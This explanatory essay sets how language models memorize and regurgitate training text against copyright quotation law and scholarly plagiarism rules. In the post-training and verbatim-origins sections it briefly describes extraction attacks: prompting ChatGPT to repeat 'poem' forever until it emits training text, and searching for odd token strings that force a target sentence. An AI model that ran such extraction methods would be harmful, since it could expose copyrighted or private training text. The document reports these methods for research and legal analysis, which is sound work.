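# Separating legitimate quotation from training-data regurgitation in language models

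## Memorized text, quotation and copying in model output

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models, which companies train on very large collections of books, web pages and other writing. Much of what a chatbot writes appears in no earlier document, but a model can also reproduce passages of its training text word for word, occasionally for hundreds of pages. This can happen whether the user asks for a famous speech or an original story.

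### How a passage gets into a model

Language models generate text in tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Given the text so far, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. A separate procedure, called decoding, picks one token and adds it to the text, and the process repeats. *The Files are in the Computer* (Cooper and Grimmelmann, 2024), an essay that explains memorization to lawyers, uses the example "once upon a". A model trained on many fairy tales might give "time" a probability of 95 percent and "midnight" a small one, because Poe's "The Raven" begins "Once upon a midnight". Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, so the same prompt produces the same output. Most chatbots instead draw tokens at random according to their probabilities, so the same question can get different answers.

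A model stores what it retains from training in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. At each step, the training software runs the model on a batch of text, checks how much probability the model gave to each actual next token, and adjusts the weights to raise that probability. The same procedure can produce general patterns of English or the exact wording of a page from a novel.

The difference shows up in the arithmetic. The probability that a model produces a whole passage *y* after a prompt *p* is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

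$$q(y \mid p) = \prod_{t} q(y_t \mid p, y_{<t})$$

If each of fifty tokens has a probability of one half, the passage will turn up about once in 10^15 attempts. If each has a probability of 0.99, it will turn up in about 60 percent of them. Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, describe memorization as this second situation, a distribution so sharply peaked that one continuation dominates. Their extreme case is *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*. From a short snippet of the book's opening, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B generated all 304 pages with a 99.2 percent match, and most of the differences were formatting or American spelling. The same procedure failed on Richard Kadrey's *Sandman Slim*, which was also in the training data: the model produced a plausible noir monologue with the right character names and none of the book's text beyond the prompt.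 (German and English courts have disagreed on whether weights can themselves be a copy in law.)

Repetition explains much of the contrast. *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs*, a survey by Xiong, Zhao and colleagues (2025), cites an experiment in which models trained on unfiltered data emitted memorized text about ten times as often as models trained on data with duplicates removed. It also reports that larger models memorize more. But models memorize some passages that appear only a few times. In *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) investigated why, using Pythia, a family of models whose training data and intermediate snapshots are public. They compared three groups of passages: memorized passages that occur more than five times in the data, memorized passages that occur five times or fewer, and passages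 the models had not memorized. For each passage, they measured how closely a weight change caused by the passage itself aligns with the direction that makes it more probable, and how far the changes caused by all the other text align with or oppose that direction.

On the first measure, a cosine from −1 to 1, the often-repeated passages in the one-billion-parameter model scored 0.3 to 0.4, the rare memorized ones around 0.25 and the rest around 0.18. The second measure showed that other training text kept working against the often-repeated passages, which would have been overwritten without repetition, but barely affected the rare memorized ones. The samples were small, with 32 passages per group, and the models are far smaller than commercial ones, but the result fits both observations that repetition matters a great deal and that a passage can sometimes be memorized without it.

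The evidence is mixed on whether distinctive wording makes text easier to memorize. Xiong and colleagues report strong memorization of names, web addresses and uncommon phrases, especially where the vocabulary is large enough to encode them as single tokens. However, *Memory Dial* (2026) reports that sequences of common tokens were easier to memorize than sequences of rare ones, at every strength of a training setting that encourages memorization. Part of that gap must reflect how predictable common tokens are, since the common sequences were already ahead with the setting at zero. Even so, the result is a reason not to assume that models memorize only distinctive prose.

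### What post-training adds

After this first round of training, a model only continues text, so it may well follow a question with more questions. Post-training teaches it to answer. Developers train it further on example conversations, then usually on pairs of answers so that it makes the preferred one more probable (preference optimization), and often by reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behavior earns a high score. It doesn't make much sense to speak of a request until this stage, when the prompt becomes an instruction that an answer can fit or not.

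Post-training also changes when a model reproduces stored text. *ParaPO* (Chen, Brahman and colleagues, 2025) compared the base model Llama 3.1 8B with Tulu 3, a chatbot built from it. Given 200 tokens from a book, the base model reproduced more than half of the next 50 in 16 percent of cases, and Tulu did so in 1.2 percent. But when asked directly for the opening of a public-domain book or for a named poem, Tulu succeeded slightly more often than the base model, in 28 percent of cases against 26.5, so it had evidently retained the passages. An older attack on ChatGPT also showed that a chatbot can retain text it does not normally reproduce. Researchers asked it to repeat a single word such as "poem" forever, and it eventually stopped behaving like a chatbot and began to output training text. Xiong and colleagues report that it produced up to 150 times as much training text as it did in response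 to typical queries.

The provider of a commercial chatbot can filter prompts before they reach the model and outputs before they reach the user. A model may therefore have memorized a passage, and even generate it, without any user seeing it.

### Memorization, regurgitation, extraction

Lawsuits and research papers use the words *memorization*, *regurgitation* and *extraction* loosely, but Cooper and Grimmelmann define them precisely. A model has memorized a piece of training text when an exact or near-exact copy of a substantial portion of that text can be reconstructed from the model by any means. Regurgitation occurs when the model outputs such a copy, whatever the user intended. Extraction is regurgitation that the user set out to cause.

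Memorization is a property of a model's weights, fixed once training ends, while regurgitation and extraction happen when the model is used. Every regurgitation is evidence of memorization, but a model can memorize text it never regurgitates. Cooper and Grimmelmann compare this to Google Books, which holds complete scans but permanently withholds one page in ten from its search results.

Cooper and Grimmelmann deliberately leave "substantial" and "near-exact" open in their definition of memorization. Researchers who want to measure memorization need a stricter definition. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022) counts a string as extractable if the model, given the words that preceded it in training, produces exactly that string under greedy decoding. For example, given "My phone number is", the model must continue with the right digits. Tests of this type miss a lot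 of memorized text. In one example that Cooper and Grimmelmann reproduce, a model continued an encyclopedia entry on a sea snail correctly for thirty words, then wrote "Description" where the original has "Distribution", and the test recorded a failure.

Usage varies even for a single author. In the later article with Lemley, Cooper uses "regurgitation" only for *unintentional* reproduction. The broader definition applies from here on. Under it, a user who asks for the Gettysburg Address and gets it from the model's weights has caused a regurgitation, and also an extraction, because the user meant to get a copy. The same is true of an alphabetical list of the fifty US states, which Cooper and Grimmelmann give as an example of memorization that everybody wants.

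These terms describe how the model came to output the text, not whether anyone had a use for it. A separate distinction covers that. *Requested quotation* is verbatim text that the user asked for or plainly wanted, and *unrequested copying* is verbatim training text in an answer to a request that didn't call for it. Chen and colleagues observe that both draw on the same stored passages. Erasing a passage to keep the model from copying it into stories therefore also keeps the model from quoting it to a user who asks for it by name.

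### Four origins of verbatim text

A passage in a model's answer may match an existing document because the model memorized the text during training. The model may also have copied it from the user's prompt or from a document the system retrieved, or the wording may be what many writers would have chosen.

Copying from the prompt is easy to recognize when a user pastes in an essay for proofreading, but in experiments it can be mistaken for memorization. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) gave a chatbot 3,000 passages from its training data and 3,000 that it had never been trained on, and told it to repeat them. It repeated both sets equally well. Had they tested only the training passages, the high success rate would have looked like memorization. Prompts can also supply a text less visibly. An earlier method used an algorithm to search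 for odd strings of tokens that make a model output a target sentence, and had produced a well-known line by the hockey player Wayne Gretzky. Cooper and colleagues repeated this on Llama 2, then did the same with a remark that a basketball player made in 2026, which the model could not have memorized because its training had ended long before.

Many products use retrieval, which means they search the web or a private database and give the model what they find along with the user's question. Google's search engine uses its Gemini models this way. The model copies from a retrieved page much as it would copy from a prompt, but the user may never have seen the page. The software has a record of where the words came from, so it can attach a link. Text reproduced from the model's weights comes with no comparable record. Lemley and Cooper point out that even the people who build a model typically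 can't say where in it a given piece of information is stored.

Whether a match could be a coincidence depends mostly on its length. A model won't reproduce a chapter by accident, but it might reproduce a few words. Cooper and colleagues had the open model OLMo 2 32B continue Wikipedia passages and checked whether the next ten tokens matched the original. They did for 7.5 percent of passages in the training data and about 1.8 percent of passages that were not in it. This means roughly a quarter of the matches on training passages were due to predictable prose rather than memorization.

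Their remedy is to compare like with like. Take *N* passages that the model cannot have seen but that resemble the suspect one in source, format and length, and compute a score for each, normally the probability that the model produces it. The suspect passage then receives the value

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1 + \text{number of unseen passages that score at least as high}}{N+1}$$

If a passage scores higher than all 99 unseen comparison passages, the probability that an unseen passage would do that well by luck is 1 in 100. This guarantee depends on how well the comparison passages match the tested one, which researchers can try to ensure but can't be certain of. For fifty-token passages from books, the method can detect memorization in Llama 3.1 70B even when the model's probability of generating the passage is as low as 10^-27, far too small for it ever to appear in use. Cooper and colleagues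 therefore want to call a memorized text "extractable" only if it would almost certainly emerge within a realistic number of attempts.

Text in stock formats can produce false positives in memorization tests, even in longer passages. *Apertus* (2025), the technical report on a family of open models, describes tables, recipe lists and contents pages that scored as memorized across 500 tokens. Their vocabulary was so repetitive that a model that had learned the template could fill in most of the rest.

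### Three questions and five cases

When an answer contains somebody else's sentences, we can ask whether the user requested them, whether the reuse is permitted, and whether the answer marks them as a quotation and names the source. People often treat these as a single question about "copying", although each needs its own kind of evidence.

Any evidence that the user requested a text is in the conversation, but the facts that determine permission may not be, because permission depends on copyright law, a licence or an institution's rules. Cooper and Grimmelmann note that a regurgitated text may be in the public domain, licensed, or too slight for copyright to protect. An output that would infringe on its own may also become lawful through what the user does with it, such as using it in a parody. Of the three matters, a reader can check only marking by looking at the answer, and only if they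 already suspect a source. A quotation is therefore legitimate only by a particular standard, legal or scholarly, and the two standards have different requirements.

Five cases, simple enough to carry through the legal and technical discussion, separate the questions.

| Case | Requested? | Permitted by copyright law? | Marked and attributed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A user asks for the Gettysburg Address and receives it | Yes | Yes; it is in the public domain | Yes; the request names it |
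| A user asks for the full lyrics of a current song and receives them | Yes | Doubtful without a licence | Yes; the request names it |
| A critic asks for 40 words of a modern novel to discuss in a review | Yes | Probably, depending on the country and the use | Yes, if the review does so |
| A user asks for a new story, and one paragraph is memorized from a published book | No | Doubtful if the book is in copyright | No |
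| A student's essay contains a passage from a public-domain book, supplied by a chatbot | Usually not | Yes | No |

A user's request for song lyrics doesn't create permission to reproduce them. In November 2025 a Munich court held that lyrics in ChatGPT's output infringed copyright, a decision now under appeal.

A language model could produce the same forty words of a novel in two answers, once as a quotation in a piece of criticism and once as unattributed text in a story, using the same weights and with the same probabilities. Software that only compares output with a library of books would treat the two answers alike, so it would either flag the legitimate quotation or miss the copying in the story.

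The objection in the student's case is scholarly rather than legal, since copyright isn't at issue but a reader will take the sentences for the student's own work. The student asked a chatbot for help and saw no quotation marks, and so may not have known that the chatbot was repeating another person's writing.

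## Quotation in copyright law

Copyright gives an author, or whoever has acquired the rights, exclusive control over the copying of a text, and copying even a few sentences can infringe it. Legal systems make an exception for quotation, so a critic can print a paragraph of a novel without the novelist's permission if the use meets certain conditions. Legislators and judges developed these conditions with human writers in mind, who copy a passage into their own work. Most of the conditions depend on facts outside the copied words, such as how the work was first made public or why the passage is being quoted.

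### Text that anyone may copy

Text can be reproduced without relying on an exception once its copyright has expired. In the EU and the UK, copyright usually lasts until seventy years after the author's death. In the United States, copyright in older books lasts at most ninety-five years from publication. Lincoln delivered the Gettysburg Address in 1863 and died in 1865, so it is out of copyright under both rules. But a book can be out of copyright in one country and protected in another. Agatha Christie published *The Murder at the Vicarage* in 1930 and died in 1976, so anyone in the United States has been able to reprint the whole novel since January 2026, but a British publisher will need a licence until the end of 2046.

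Copyright does not protect facts, only the words used to express them. In *Feist v. Rural* (1991), the US Supreme Court let a publisher copy names and numbers from another company's telephone directory. Titles, names and slogans are usually too short for protection, though there is no fixed minimum length. In *Infopaq* (2009), a case about a Danish press-clipping service, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) held that copyright can protect an extract of eleven words if it expresses the author's own intellectual creation.

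US law also requires some creativity, and a September 2026 ruling shows how little is enough. Thomson Reuters editors write headnotes, short summaries of the legal points in a court opinion, for the company's Westlaw database. They try to keep each one under 800 characters and generally follow the court's own language, which nobody owns. In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc* (2026), the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, nevertheless found a "creative spark" in the headnotes and held that copyright protects them. Authors Alliance, a nonprofit that promotes wide access to authors' work, argues in *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) that the judges misapplied merger, the doctrine that leaves wording unprotected when there are only a few ways to express an idea.

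The trial judge in that case compared 2,830 headnotes with the underlying opinions and with the questions that the defendant's contractors had written from the headnotes. For 2,243 headnotes, he found that no reasonable juror could doubt the copying. He needed all three texts to decide this. A reader who sees only a headnote can't tell which of its words came from the judicial opinion and are free to copy.

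### The treaty and the national rules

Nearly every country belongs to the Berne Convention, the main international copyright treaty. Its Article 10 permits quotation from a work that has lawfully become available to the public, provided the quotation is compatible with "fair practice" and no longer than its purpose justifies. The article also requires the quoter to mention the source, and the author's name if it appears on the work. The treaty doesn't define "quotation". Ricketson (2003), in *WIPO Study on Limitations and Exceptions of Copyright and Related Rights*, writes that the word usually means taking part of a larger whole, such as a group of words from a speech.

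Most exceptions in the treaty are optional, but Ricketson describes this one as mandatory for every member. Aplin and Bently (2020) go further in *Global Mandatory Fair Use*, arguing that because Article 10(1) mentions no particular purposes, a country may not restrict quotation to criticism or review, at least not inflexibly. On their reading, the main limit on the exception is the condition of fair practice. They add that countries could agree on a quotation exception only after settling on that phrase. But someone sued for quoting normally has to rely on national law, and some national laws permit less.

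The United States has no separate rule for quotation. Section 107 of its Copyright Act, which belongs to the statute's *Limitations on exclusive rights*, permits "fair use" for purposes such as criticism, comment, news reporting, teaching, scholarship and research. Courts weigh four factors:

1. the purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial;
2. the nature of the copied work;
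3. the amount and substantiality of the portion used, in relation to the whole work;
4. the effect on the potential market for the work, or on its value.

Article 5(3)(d) of the EU's 2001 InfoSoc Directive lets member states permit quotations "for purposes such as criticism or review". The work must already be lawfully available to the public, and the quoter must name the source and author unless this is impossible. The use must also follow fair practice and go no further than its specific purpose requires. Under Article 5(5), no exception may conflict with the normal exploitation of a work or unreasonably harm its owner's legitimate interests.

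Section 51 of Germany's copyright act, the UrhG, permits quoting a published work to the extent that the particular purpose justifies. Its examples include quoting passages in an independent work and reproducing an entire work in a scholarly one to explain its contents. Section 63 requires the quoter to name the source. Since 2018, section 51 has also covered pictures of a quoted work, so an art historian who quotes a painting can use a photograph of it even if the photograph has its own copyright.

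Until 2014 British law allowed quotation only for limited purposes, chiefly criticism, review and news reporting. Section 30(1ZA) of the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act now covers quotation "for criticism or review or otherwise". Its conditions are much like the directive's, and the use must also be "fair dealing", which judges assess case by case.

| | United States | EU and Germany | United Kingdom |
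|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier publication | Weighed, not required | Required, and it must be lawful | Required; an unauthorized release doesn't count |
| Purpose | Open; courts compare it with the original's | Must relate to the quoter's own ideas | Open, if the dealing is fair |
| Amount | Weighed by quantity and importance | No more than the purpose requires | No more than the purpose requires |
| Naming the source | Not required | Required unless impossible | Required unless impossible |
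| Market effect | Weighed | No conflict with normal exploitation | Part of fairness |

A quotation must meet all the European conditions to qualify for the exception, whereas American courts weigh the four fair use factors together, so a quoter can do badly on one and still win. The Third Circuit repeated the Supreme Court's warning against simplifying the task with "bright-line rules" in *American Society for Testing & Materials v. UpCodes, Inc* (2026). It also repeated that fair use is a defence, so the person who copied has to prove it.

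### Whether the work was already public

A quoter cannot meet this condition by writing carefully, because it depends on what somebody else did with the work earlier. The CJEU's *Spiegel Online* (2019) shows how fine the distinctions can be. Volker Beck, a member of the German parliament, had written a manuscript on the criminal law of sexual offences against minors, which appeared under a pseudonym in a 1988 book. The publisher changed the title and shortened a sentence, and Beck later claimed that these changes distorted his meaning. When the manuscript turned up in an archive in 2013, he posted both versions on his website, with a statement on every page dissociating himself from the text. The news site Spiegel Online then published an article arguing that he had misled the public, and offered both versions for download without his statements.

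The CJEU held that Beck's own posting had made the documents lawfully available only together with those statements. If the 1988 publisher had no right to make its changes, the book version had not been lawfully published in that form either. Whether the same words could be quoted could therefore depend on the form in which they were published, which a reader could not determine from the words alone.

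American law is more flexible, although an unpublished work still gets extra protection. In *Harper & Row v. Nation Enterprises* (1985), the *Nation* magazine had obtained the manuscript of former president Gerald Ford's memoirs without permission and printed an article based on it shortly before the book was due. *Time* magazine, which had bought the right to run the first excerpts, then cancelled the deal and withheld the remaining $12,500. The Supreme Court ruled against the *Nation*, giving great weight to the author's right to decide when a work first appears. Congress later added a sentence to section 107 making clear that a work's unpublished status does not by itself rule out fair use.

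### What the quoter is doing with it

In *Spiegel Online*, the EU's Court of Justice described quotation as using a work to illustrate an assertion, defend an opinion or allow an intellectual comparison. The quoter must establish "a direct and close link" between the quoted work and their own reflections, and the quoted work must remain secondary to those reflections. The form of the quotation matters less, and the court accepted that a link to a downloadable file can qualify. It left the German courts to decide whether publishing the two linked documents in full had gone too far. Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled for Spiegel Online in 2020, but under the separate exception for reporting current events.

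The CJEU's *Pelham* (2019), decided on the same day, concerned a hip-hop song whose producers had copied and looped about two seconds of rhythm from a Kraftwerk recording. The court held that a quoter must intend to enter into "dialogue" with the work, and that no dialogue is possible if the work can't be identified. A borrowed sentence, however short, is therefore not a quotation if it reads as part of the borrower's own prose and gives no sign of its origin.

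The Kraftwerk dispute returned to the CJEU, which ruled in April 2026 on the related exception for pastiche. According to Wolters Kluwer's *All you need is dialogue*, the court again required a recognizable dialogue with the older work and excluded concealed copying, but it held that the user's intention was irrelevant as long as someone familiar with the original would recognize the pastiche. The IPKat's *CJEU delivers pastiche-style judgment on … pastiche* also reports that the purpose must be objectively identifiable, so a court need not investigate anyone's state of mind. The ruling did not change the 2019 test for quotation, which still refers to intention. Judges will probably infer that intention from the text around the quotation, since they seldom have better evidence.

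American judges ask whether the new use serves the same purpose as the original. *Andy Warhol Foundation v. Goldsmith* (2023) concerned a series of silkscreens that Warhol had based on Lynn Goldsmith's photograph of the musician Prince. After Prince died in 2016, Warhol's foundation licensed one of them to a magazine publisher for a commemorative issue. Warhol had visibly changed the portrait, but the Supreme Court found that the magazine used the silkscreen for much the same purpose as Goldsmith's photograph, to illustrate a story about Prince. This counted against the foundation on the first fair-use factor. The Court ruled only on that licence, and the same silkscreen might well have fared better in a textbook on Warhol's art.

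A use can also have a new purpose when the words don't change. In *UpCodes*, a company had put ten technical standards for steel and aluminium on its website, verbatim and in full. The standards body ASTM owned the copyright and sold copies. However, cities such as Philadelphia had adopted a building code that required compliance with the standards, so builders had to follow text that the code itself didn't include. The Third Circuit held that UpCodes was likely to succeed in its fair use defence. ASTM published the standards to describe current best practice, while UpCodes published them to show what the law is. The judges considered that the site displayed outdated versions if those were still law, arranged standards by jurisdiction and included local amendments.

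*ASTM v. UpCodes is a Troubling Misapplication of Warhol's Transformative Use Clarifications*, from the Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners, argues that the judges confused UpCodes' stated mission with the actual purpose of its copying. The opinion quotes the mission statement but relies on those features of the site, which would be there even without the statement. The objection is stronger against another part of the case. ASTM also sells a package of standards used in building codes, which may serve much the same purpose as the UpCodes website, and the judges said they lacked the evidence to compare the two. The ruling only denied ASTM an injunction before trial, so that comparison could still matter.

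Five months later, the same court reached the opposite result in *ROSS*. ROSS had used Westlaw headnotes to train a legal search engine, advertised it against Westlaw and persuaded some law firms to switch. The Third Circuit described the dispute as "an ordinary copyright case" and found that ROSS had used the headnotes for a highly similar purpose, to compete directly with Westlaw. Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win* calls it the first US appellate ruling on whether AI training can be fair use. Its bearing on quotation is limited, because ROSS's search engine showed users passages from court opinions and never the headnotes. Both decisions apply the existing four fair use factors without changing them.

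Purpose belongs to the person who uses the quotation, and the surrounding text usually provides evidence of it. The quoted words themselves provide almost none. (When a chatbot supplies the words, it is harder to say whose purpose matters.)

### How much is too much

Copyright law sets no number of words that is always safe to quote. The *Nation*'s article on Ford's memoirs quoted about 300 words from a manuscript of some 200,000, or 0.15 percent, but the Supreme Court still counted the amount against the magazine. The quotations came from what the Court called "the heart of the book", Ford's account of his pardon of Richard Nixon. They were also the parts that readers most wanted, and they made up about 13 percent of the article. The magazine was free to report the facts in its own words, but not to take Ford's most valuable wording before he had published it.

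*Harper & Row v. Nation Enterprises* is weaker evidence about a typical book review than its famous word count suggests, because the manuscript was unpublished, the *Nation* knew it had no authorization, and *Time* had backed out of a contract. A critic who quotes 300 words from a long, published novel is in a much stronger legal position. But a publisher's guideline of 300 words, or any other number, is house policy and gives no legal protection.

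Copying an entire work can be lawful, too. The Third Circuit noted that copying everything would ordinarily weigh against fair use, but UpCodes had to show each standard in full because the law had adopted all of it. ASTM argued that UpCodes should at least have left out the appendices, which were not mandatory. The court disagreed, citing a steel pipe standard with a limit on wall thickness that builders could apply only by consulting a table in the appendix.

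A system that displays other people's text can also be designed to limit how much it shows. In *Authors Guild v. Google* (2015), another federal appeals court held that Google could scan millions of books without permission, let users search them and show short snippets of the results. The snippets were not quotations in the European sense, since Google did not comment on them. The court accepted them partly because Google restricted what users could see. Google divided a typical page into eight snippets and displayed no more than three per search, always the same ones for a given search term in a given book. It withheld some pages entirely and permanently blocked one snippet on each of the others. It showed nothing from dictionaries or cookbooks, where a single snippet might give readers all they wanted. After weeks of repeated searching, the plaintiffs' researchers had recovered at most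 16 percent of a book, in scattered pieces.

Besides the number of words quoted, a judge needs to know the length of the original to work out what share of it they represent, and somebody has to have read the original to decide whether they are its heart. The European test also requires more than a word count, because whether 40 words are more than needed to make a point depends on what the point is.

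### The source and the market

Attribution is the only condition of quotation that a quoter can meet entirely within the text. EU and UK law require it unless it is impossible. American law doesn't require it for fair use, and printing a whole novel without permission is infringement even if the author is named. Leaving the name out may be plagiarism, which violates scholarly and journalistic rules more than copyright law.

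The effect on the market is the hardest condition to judge from the text alone. Under US law, the relevant harm is substitution, where readers take the copy and no longer want the original. A harsh review that quotes a novel may destroy its sales, but not because the quotations have replaced the book. Courts also consider what would happen if many others did the same, so a small use can matter more than it would in isolation. The quoter bears the burden of proof here as well, and the Supreme Court has warned that fair use is difficult to prove without favourable evidence about the market.

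The judges in the Google case said that some lost sales don't count as copyright harm, because copyright doesn't protect facts. For example, a student who needs the year in which Franklin Roosevelt caught polio might find it in a snippet and no longer need to buy the biography.

Neither side in *UpCodes* had strong evidence on the fourth factor, market effect. ASTM earned about 70 percent of its revenue from its standards but hadn't shown how much came from those that had become law. Sales of the ten standards in question had fallen sharply once newer versions appeared, which suggested little demand for old ones. The Third Circuit left the fourth factor undecided and ruled for UpCodes on the strength of the other three. In *ROSS*, where the factors were split, the trial judge had reached the opposite result. According to Jenner & Block's *Court Decides that Use of Copyrighted Works in AI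 Training Is Not*, he found that the first and fourth factors outweighed the second and third.

European law protects the market for a work through Article 5(5), which the CJEU reads to mean that a quotation may not be so extensive that it conflicts with normal exploitation of the work. British judges consider whether a dealing competes with the copyright owner when they decide whether it is fair. In *Ashdown v Telegraph* (2001), the Sunday Telegraph had printed long extracts from Paddy Ashdown's confidential record of a meeting with Tony Blair. The Court of Appeal ruled against the newspaper, partly because its story undercut Ashdown's plan to publish his own diaries.

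### A speech, a song and a novel

Suppose a person, rather than a chatbot, does the copying in the first three of the five cases. Anyone may print the whole Gettysburg Address, for any purpose, with or without Lincoln's name. The only complication is that a modern translation has its own copyright, so printing a Spanish version may require permission.

Someone who posts the full lyrics of a current song with only the title and the songwriter's name is unlikely to be quoting under EU law, because they make no argument for the lyrics to illustrate. In the United States, every fair use factor weighs against the poster: the lyrics are creative work, the poster has taken all of them, readers use the copy as they would use a licensed one, and publishers already sell such licences. A musicologist who analyses the song line by line has a stronger case, and in Germany section 51 may even allow her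 to print the whole text if her explanation needs it. Most writers on music will need much less, though even two lines can be a tenth of a 200-word song.

A critic who quotes 40 words of a modern novel in a review will normally have a valid defence under European, British and American law. The novel is published, the passage supports a judgment about it, and the excerpt is too short to substitute for the book. The legal systems differ when the details change. If the critic omits the novelist's name, the quotation fails the European and British conditions, but an American court would give the omission little weight. If the words come from a proof leaked before publication, the European and British quotation exceptions do not apply, while an American court would weigh the leak heavily without treating it as decisive.

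Suppose a novelist puts the same 40 words at the front of her own book as an epigraph, with the author's name beneath, and doesn't discuss them. Under the CJEU's test she would have to show that her novel is in some sort of dialogue with the passage, and a merely decorative epigraph might fail. If Aplin and Bently are right about the Berne Convention, a country shouldn't reject her use only because its purpose isn't criticism. The words "or otherwise" in British law leave more room, although lower courts there still follow the CJEU's older judgments. An American court would apply the four fair use factors, and it would help her that the quotation is short and doesn't substitute for the book it came from. In 2013 a federal court in Mississippi dismissed a claim over a Woody Allen film in which a character slightly misquotes a nine-word line by William Faulkner and names him.

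## Quotation in scholarship and journalism

Copyright law protects the owner of a text, while the quotation rules in scholarship and journalism protect the reader, who should be able to tell whose words are on the page, and the original writer, who deserves credit even for work that anyone may copy. Universities, journals and editors enforce these rules, and a writer who breaks them may face a retraction or lose a job. The rules also specify how a quotation should look in far more detail than copyright law does.

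### What a quotation has to show

Readers take the words between quotation marks to be exactly what the source wrote or said, so even an accurate summary doesn't belong there. The Associated Press Stylebook, which many American newsrooms follow, prohibits altering a quotation, even to correct minor grammar. The New York Times also forbids its reporters to tidy up what people say. The Times broke that rule when it attributed to Pierre Poilievre, the Canadian opposition leader, words that came from an AI-generated summary of his views. *AI in journalism*, a running list of such mishaps, describes the case (Tobitt, 2026).

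Scholars may change a quotation as long as they show the change. Three dots mark an omission, square brackets enclose an added or altered word, and "sic" marks an error in the original. Style manuals also permit a few unmarked changes, such as capitalizing the first letter to fit the new sentence. A properly marked omission can still misrepresent the source, for example if it removes a "not".

Short quotations take quotation marks, but longer ones usually go in an indented block without them. In APA Style, used in psychology and many other sciences, a block starts at 40 words. The *Chicago Manual of Style*, popular with historians and book publishers, suggests about 100. A 40-word quotation from a novel would therefore appear without quotation marks in a psychology journal and with them in a history book, and software that looks only for quotation marks would miss the one in the journal.

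The reader must also be able to find the source. Scholars give the author, the work and usually a page number, while journalists tend to name the speaker or publication in the sentence and add a link. When a text exists in different versions, a historian would also say which one she is quoting. For example, five copies of the Gettysburg Address survive in Lincoln's handwriting, and two of them lack the words "under God".

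As in copyright law, how much to quote depends on the writer's purpose. APA advises authors to paraphrase more often than they quote, since a paraphrase lets them fit the material to their argument. But a literary critic discussing a sentence's rhythm has to quote the sentence.

### Plagiarism and infringement

A writer who leaves out the source may be committing plagiarism. The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises journals on such cases, defines plagiarism as presenting the work of others as one's own "without proper acknowledgment". JMIR, a publisher of medical journals, quotes this definition in its own policy. For federally funded health research in the US, *Plagiarism* (2024), a section of the Code of Federal Regulations, defines it as appropriating another person's ideas, processes, results or words without appropriate credit. This specifically includes unattributed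 copying of sentences and paragraphs that "materially misleads the reader" about what the author contributed.

None of this depends on who owns the copyright, so plagiarism and infringement can occur together or separately.

| | Infringes copyright | Doesn't infringe copyright |
|---|---|---|
| Plagiarism | A blogger posts a current newspaper column under his own name | A novelist passes off a page of Dickens as her own |
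| Not plagiarism | A website reprints a whole current poem, naming the poet but without a licence | A critic quotes 40 words of a novel in a review and names the author |

A novelist who passes off a passage from Dickens as her own deceives her readers, but nobody can sue her for infringement, because Dickens died in 1870 and his work is out of copyright. A website that reprints a poem under the poet's name without permission deceives nobody, but the poet may lose sales or a fee. A student who buys an essay and all the rights to it still plagiarizes if he hands it in as his own, though he infringes no copyright. A student who hands in a passage that a chatbot reproduced from a public-domain book is in the same position as the novelist, except that he may not know the passage was copied.

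Plagiarism also covers ideas, which copyright does not protect. Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, asked 13 experts to check 50 research documents written by language models against existing work. The experts judged that 24 percent of the documents either paraphrased an earlier method step by step or borrowed significantly from earlier work, without acknowledging their sources. Because the experts were told to look for similarities, they probably found more than ordinary peer reviewers would, but ordinary reviewers may also miss a lot. Automated plagiarism detectors did poorly on the same problem.

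### Stock phrases and common knowledge

Writers don't need a source for common knowledge, such as the year the Second World War ended. What counts as common knowledge depends on the audience, so a fact that every cardiologist knows may need a citation in a newspaper. The exemption covers only the fact itself, so a chatbot that gives the date of a battle in the exact words of an encyclopedia may still need to credit the encyclopedia for the wording.

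Proverbs and idioms need no source. Famous lines are harder to judge, because many have known authors. A columnist who begins "It was the best of times" without naming Dickens expects readers to recognize the line, and the allusion deceives nobody. She could not do this with an obscure sentence from *Little Dorrit*, because readers would take it for her own.

Scientists often have reason to repeat wording when they describe their methods. There are few ways to report the speed and temperature of a centrifuge, and a laboratory that runs the same procedure for years has little reason to look for new ones. The federal definition of plagiarism therefore excludes limited use of identical or nearly identical phrases about a commonly used methodology. American Society for Microbiology journals allow more, accepting verbatim text in the methods section if the author cites the source, according to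 the society's *The Dos and Don'ts of Text Recycling*. JMIR, however, warns that an overlap of 10 percent may count as duplication. Software can easily apply such a threshold, but the percentage doesn't show whether the matching text is a list of chemicals or the paper's central argument.

### Reusing one's own text

Much of the repeated text in science comes from researchers who copy themselves. MIT calls this text recycling in its authorship guidelines and defines it as reusing parts of one's own earlier work without presenting them as a quotation. The usual guidance comes from the Text Recycling Research Project, a group of American academics who studied how common the practice is, what editors think of it and whether it is legal. Hall, Moskovitz and Pemberton (2021) turned the findings into a guide for researchers, *Understanding Text Recycling*.

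The project judges recycling by where the text came from and what the new document adds. Turning a grant proposal or a conference abstract into a paper is common and generally acceptable. Reusing part of a published paper in a new one with its own contribution may be acceptable, depending on the case. Republishing a whole article for a different audience, such as in translation, requires permission from the publisher and openness with editors and readers. The rules exist mainly to prevent publishing the same article twice for the same audience.

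Some recycling is normal. ASM cites a 2020 study of 400 papers that found about three recycled sentences per article, with 15 percent of research groups recycling significant amounts. Authors often reword the old sentences to avoid trouble, but this can make it harder to see what changed between studies, as Science Editor (2023) shows with three papers by one group. An exact copy is more useful to a reader who wants to know whether the procedure was the same.

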